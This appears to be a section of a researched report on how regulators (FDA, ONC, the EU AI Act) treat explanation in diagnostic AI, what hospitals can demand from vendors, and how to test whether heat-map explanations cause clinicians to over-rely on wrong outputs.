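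3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on these criteria on 6 January 2026 (law firm Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026), then replaced the new version on 29 January. The current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is final but not legally binding. A transcript from the consultancy Innolitics, *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), gives the details.

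A program that looks for a pneumothorax on a chest film fails the first criterion, however well it explains its output, so the FDA oversees it as a device. Under the guidance, the FDA does not enforce device rules for a program that takes a radiologist's written findings and drafts a summary with a suggested diagnosis, but if the same program analyses the image to produce the findings, it is a device and the FDA does enforce them. The best-known legal test of explanation in US medicine is therefore a condition for avoiding device regulation, which most tools that come with heat maps cannot avoid.

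For software whose recommendations a clinician can review independently, the FDA recommends a plain-language description of the intended patients, the required inputs, the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation. It also recommends that the output flag missing, corrupted or unexpected values for the individual patient. Ghassemi and colleagues could welcome most of this list, because it is mostly validation results and facts about the data. The FDA adds that seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient helps the clinician, but that too much information can get in the way.

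Software for urgent decisions fails the FDA's fourth criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA also cites automation bias, which it says includes both following wrong advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt.

The criterion is weak because it concerns what the software is intended to make possible. A clinician who can review the basis of a recommendation may still not notice that the recommendation is wrong. Radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about as often when they could read its step-by-step reasoning as when they got a short answer. The guidance mentions usability testing only as something developers may need "in some cases", so a hospital shouldn't assume that a vendor has measured how often users catch errors.

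### Model cards in US health records

A separate set of US rules covers the software that hospitals use for patient records. From the start of 2025, certified record software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users 31 facts about the tool, a list often called a model card. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of them, including the developer, the source of funding, the intended use, uses outside its scope, and descriptions of the training and test data. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the card to a nutrition label.

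The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, has withdrawn the requirement. The new rule was published on 28 October 2026, with an effective date of 28 December, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. The rule also ends developers' certification duties to manage the risks of these tools, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026).

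*Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, a Nonalgorithmic (2026) commentary, summarises ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, compliance costs discouraged investment, and the FDA and a federal nondiscrimination rule already addressed algorithm safety. The commentary accepts the first point but argues that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who choose and monitor tools. Many decision-support tools in record software also fall outside FDA device review, which leaves only the nondiscrimination rule.

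That objection is strong because most of what the cards contained is useful before a purchase. For example, a purchasing committee can compare the training hospitals with its own, though their names are of little use to a doctor on a night shift. The change matters less for a chest X-ray classifier that a hospital buys separately, because the rule applied to tools offered through certified record software.

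### The EU AI Act

The main requirements of the EU's AI Act apply to systems it classes as high-risk. An AI medical device is high-risk if medical device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale, as it does for most diagnostic software. Three of the Act's articles concern explanation.

| Article | What it requires | Limits for diagnostic tools |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Instructions that let the hospital interpret and use the output, including accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, any means of explaining outputs | A tool with no explanation feature can comply |
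| 14 | A design that lets people oversee the system, stay aware of automation bias and override it | It does not set a rate at which people must catch errors |
| 86 | A right for people affected by certain decisions to learn the system's role and the main elements of the decision | It covers a separate list of uses in Annex III, not medical devices as such |

The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers systems listed in Annex III, which includes those used for emergency patient triage and for deciding eligibility for public healthcare services. A patient whose radiograph went through an ordinary diagnostic classifier would therefore usually not have this right. Where the right does apply, the hospital has to explain the decision and the system's part in it, which a doctor could do without a heat map.

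The high-risk duties don't apply to medical devices yet. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that an amending law, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them by a year to 2 August 2028. Systems on the Annex III list have until 2 December 2027. Makers can also keep selling a model that was lawfully on the market before the deadline if they don't significantly change its design. A hospital that buys an older tool in 2029 might therefore receive none of the information Article 13 requires.

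The duties as written may never apply to devices. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B of the Act's Annex I. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the high-risk requirements would then apply to devices only if the Commission adopted further legislation. Supporters want device law to be the main framework, which would spare makers two overlapping sets of rules. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), which opposed a similar change in the spring, objects that devices would keep the high-risk label without any meaningful high-risk obligations.

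The July amendment moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices where they were. In *AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), Taylor Wessing expected the revision of device law to settle the question. RAPS reports in *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* that the European Parliament's health committee has since kept most of the Commission's proposal. The TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organisations, criticised the AI Act exemptions in the committee's position. The full Parliament will vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). The Council, which represents the member states, must also agree.

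### What makers publish, and what a contract can add

Makers of authorised devices often publish much less than a buyer needs. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) reviewed the public FDA summaries of 130 AI devices. Of these summaries, 93 did not report testing at more than one site, and 59 did not give the number of patients. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) covered 692 devices. Fewer than half of their summaries gave detailed performance results, and under 4% reported the race or ethnicity of the people tested.

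The European record looked similar. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2021) found no peer-reviewed evidence for 64 of 100 products sold there. Makers may hold unpublished results, so these figures measure disclosure, not the quality of the tools. Still, a hospital with only the public documents could not tell a well-tested product from a poorly tested one.

It can ask for the rest in the purchase contract. Nonalgorithmic advises US hospitals to write the 31 facts into their agreements and to ask for them again with every update. The evidence on heat maps and thresholds suggests some additions:

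- the makes of machine that produced the training images, and accuracy on each make the hospital owns
- the threshold, how the maker chose it, and whether the hospital can change it
- the score itself as well as the flag, so that clinicians can see the confidence margin
- the name of the explanation method, how the network ends, and whether the software rescales each map
- permission to run edited images through the tool, so that the hospital can test a suspected shortcut

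A large hospital group has more power to insist on these terms than a small clinic. If a vendor refuses to name its explanation method, the hospital can't interpret the heat maps and would do better to disregard them.

### Testing the display on the hospital's own clinicians

None of these documents can show how a hospital's own staff will respond to a display. An experiment can, and it needs five steps:

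1. The hospital runs the tool silently on past films whose diagnoses it has confirmed by CT, biopsy or follow-up. This measures local accuracy and collects the tool's real mistakes.
2. It assembles a set of films that deliberately includes many of those mistakes. Real mistakes are better than invented ones because they come with the explanations that the tool would actually show.
3. Each clinician reads half the films with the prediction alone and half with the prediction and its explanation. A second group of clinicians reads the same films with the displays swapped.
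4. The hospital records each diagnosis, whether it matches the tool's, and how long it took.
5. It analyses the films on which the tool was right separately from those on which it was wrong.

The test needs the prediction-alone display because most of the neurosurgeons' improvement came before they saw a heat map. The swap in step 3 prevents an easy set of films or a skilled group of readers from giving one display an advantage. Recording matches in step 4 avoids a problem in the dermatology study, where the physicians' accuracy was too low to show whether they had adopted the AI's wrong answers.

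A hospital has to evaluate missed findings separately. Many tools draw a heat map only when they flag something, so a film with a missed pneumothorax looks the same on both displays and can't be used to compare them. To learn whether the absence of a flag falsely reassures clinicians, the hospital has to compare their readings of these films with readings made without the tool.

### How many wrong outputs are enough

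Suppose that with the prediction alone, clinicians give the right diagnosis on 50% of false flags, close to the 47% for neurosurgeons whose model was wrong. The hospital wants to know if the explanation lowers this to 40%. For an 80% chance of detecting such a fall at the usual 5% significance level, the number of decisions needed with each display is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.25+0.24)}{0.10^2} \approx 385$$

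Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of correct diagnoses with the two displays. Only decisions on false flags count towards $n$, which rises steeply as the harm to be detected gets smaller.

| Fall in accuracy to detect | Decisions on false flags, per display |
|---|---|
| 50% to 30% | 91 |
| 50% to 40% | 385 |
| 50% to 45% | 1,561 |

If twenty clinicians each read 40 films with false flags, 20 with each display, they would make 400 decisions per display. If those films made up a quarter of the set, each clinician would read 160 films, which would take under three hours at a minute per film. The Tokyo pneumothorax tool raised 19 false flags on 454 sides of the chest. At that rate, the hospital would need about 960 sides to collect 40 false flags.

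The calculation treats the decisions as independent, but they aren't quite. Giving every clinician both displays removes the effect of differences in skill, but some clinicians may also respond differently to explanations, as they did in the fetal-age study. If so, the hospital needs more clinicians in the test, and its statistician should allow for differences between clinicians and between films.

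Assigning each clinician to a single display would be far more expensive. If $m$ is the number of false flags each person reads and $\rho$ is the correlation between one person's results, the requirement grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With 40 false flags and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 2.95. The hospital would then need about 1,136 decisions per display, or 58 clinicians in all.

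Most departments don't have even 20 suitable readers. Six readers would make 120 decisions per display, which is only enough to detect a fall of about 18 points or more. Several hospitals considering the same product could pool their clinicians, or the vendor could pay for a shared study.

A non-significant result doesn't prove that the display is safe. With 400 decisions per display and no observed difference, the 95% interval would run from about 7 percentage points worse to 7 better. The hospital should decide beforehand how much harm it would accept and check whether the interval rules out anything worse.

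The overall average from such a test would also be misleading, because the test set contains more errors than normal work does. Suppose the explanation raises clinicians' accuracy by 3 points when a flag is right and lowers it by 10 when the flag is wrong. In the test, where 75% of flags are right, the average change is 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 10, or −0.25 points. If 90% of flags are right in practice, the average change is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 10, or +1.7 points. The hospital can recalculate the average for any percentage of correct flags.

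Clinicians who see so many errors may also become more suspicious than they would be at work. Participants in the radiograph study by Rainey and colleagues, whose model was wrong on nine of 21 examinations, trusted AI less by the end. The test may therefore underestimate over-reliance in daily use, which is a reason to keep recording overrides after adoption. For example, Nonalgorithmic describes Medicare's trial of AI-assisted approval for treatments. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests and human reviewers raised the figure to 84%. The public learned this only because the government had kept records, which were obtained through a lawsuit.

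### Designs meant to reduce over-reliance

The simplest change to a display is to ask clinicians to commit to a diagnosis before they see the tool's. In the dermatology experiments, this left final accuracy about the same as showing the advice first. Fogliato and colleagues tested it with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Committing first therefore seems to make people more attached to their own answer without making them better at judging the AI's.

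Having clinicians answer before they see the model's output does not prevent over-reliance either. The neurosurgeons always answered first and still abandoned some correct answers when the model was wrong. The record of first answers may be more useful, because it shows the hospital which answers clinicians changed after seeing the model's output and whether the changes were right.

Showing arguments for and against a diagnosis addresses a fault in the written explanations for skin lesions, which gave only reasons in favour. If a radiologist reads that a line could be a skin fold because it continues beyond the chest wall, they can check this on the film. The main evidence in imaging is one favourable study of ten clinicians, which is too small to show how much the design helps. A language model can also write a convincing argument for a wrong diagnosis, so seeing both sides could lead a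 clinician to reject correct advice.

Showing similar past cases has had mixed results. It raised the accuracy of 16 readers by 2.1 points compared with a heat map, but when the AI was wrong, lay people judging moles did slightly worse with similar images than with the prediction alone.

Specific warnings have better support, although the evidence comes from lay people pricing apartments. A message about an unusual combination of rooms almost eliminated the harm from seeing the model's weights. The FDA's advice to point out unexpected input values applies the same idea to patients. A chest-film tool could warn that the film shows a drain, or that it comes from a make of machine the tool hasn't been tested on. General warnings may help much less. In the dog-breed experiment, people who saw only predictions gave faulty classifiers the same median rating whether or not researchers had warned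 them about false signals.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues compared several ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice. Their 199 participants, who were not clinicians, chose ingredients to replace in meals. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to ask for it, and some had to wait for it. Together, these designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a hospital that lets staff pick their favourite display may choose one that makes errors harder to catch.
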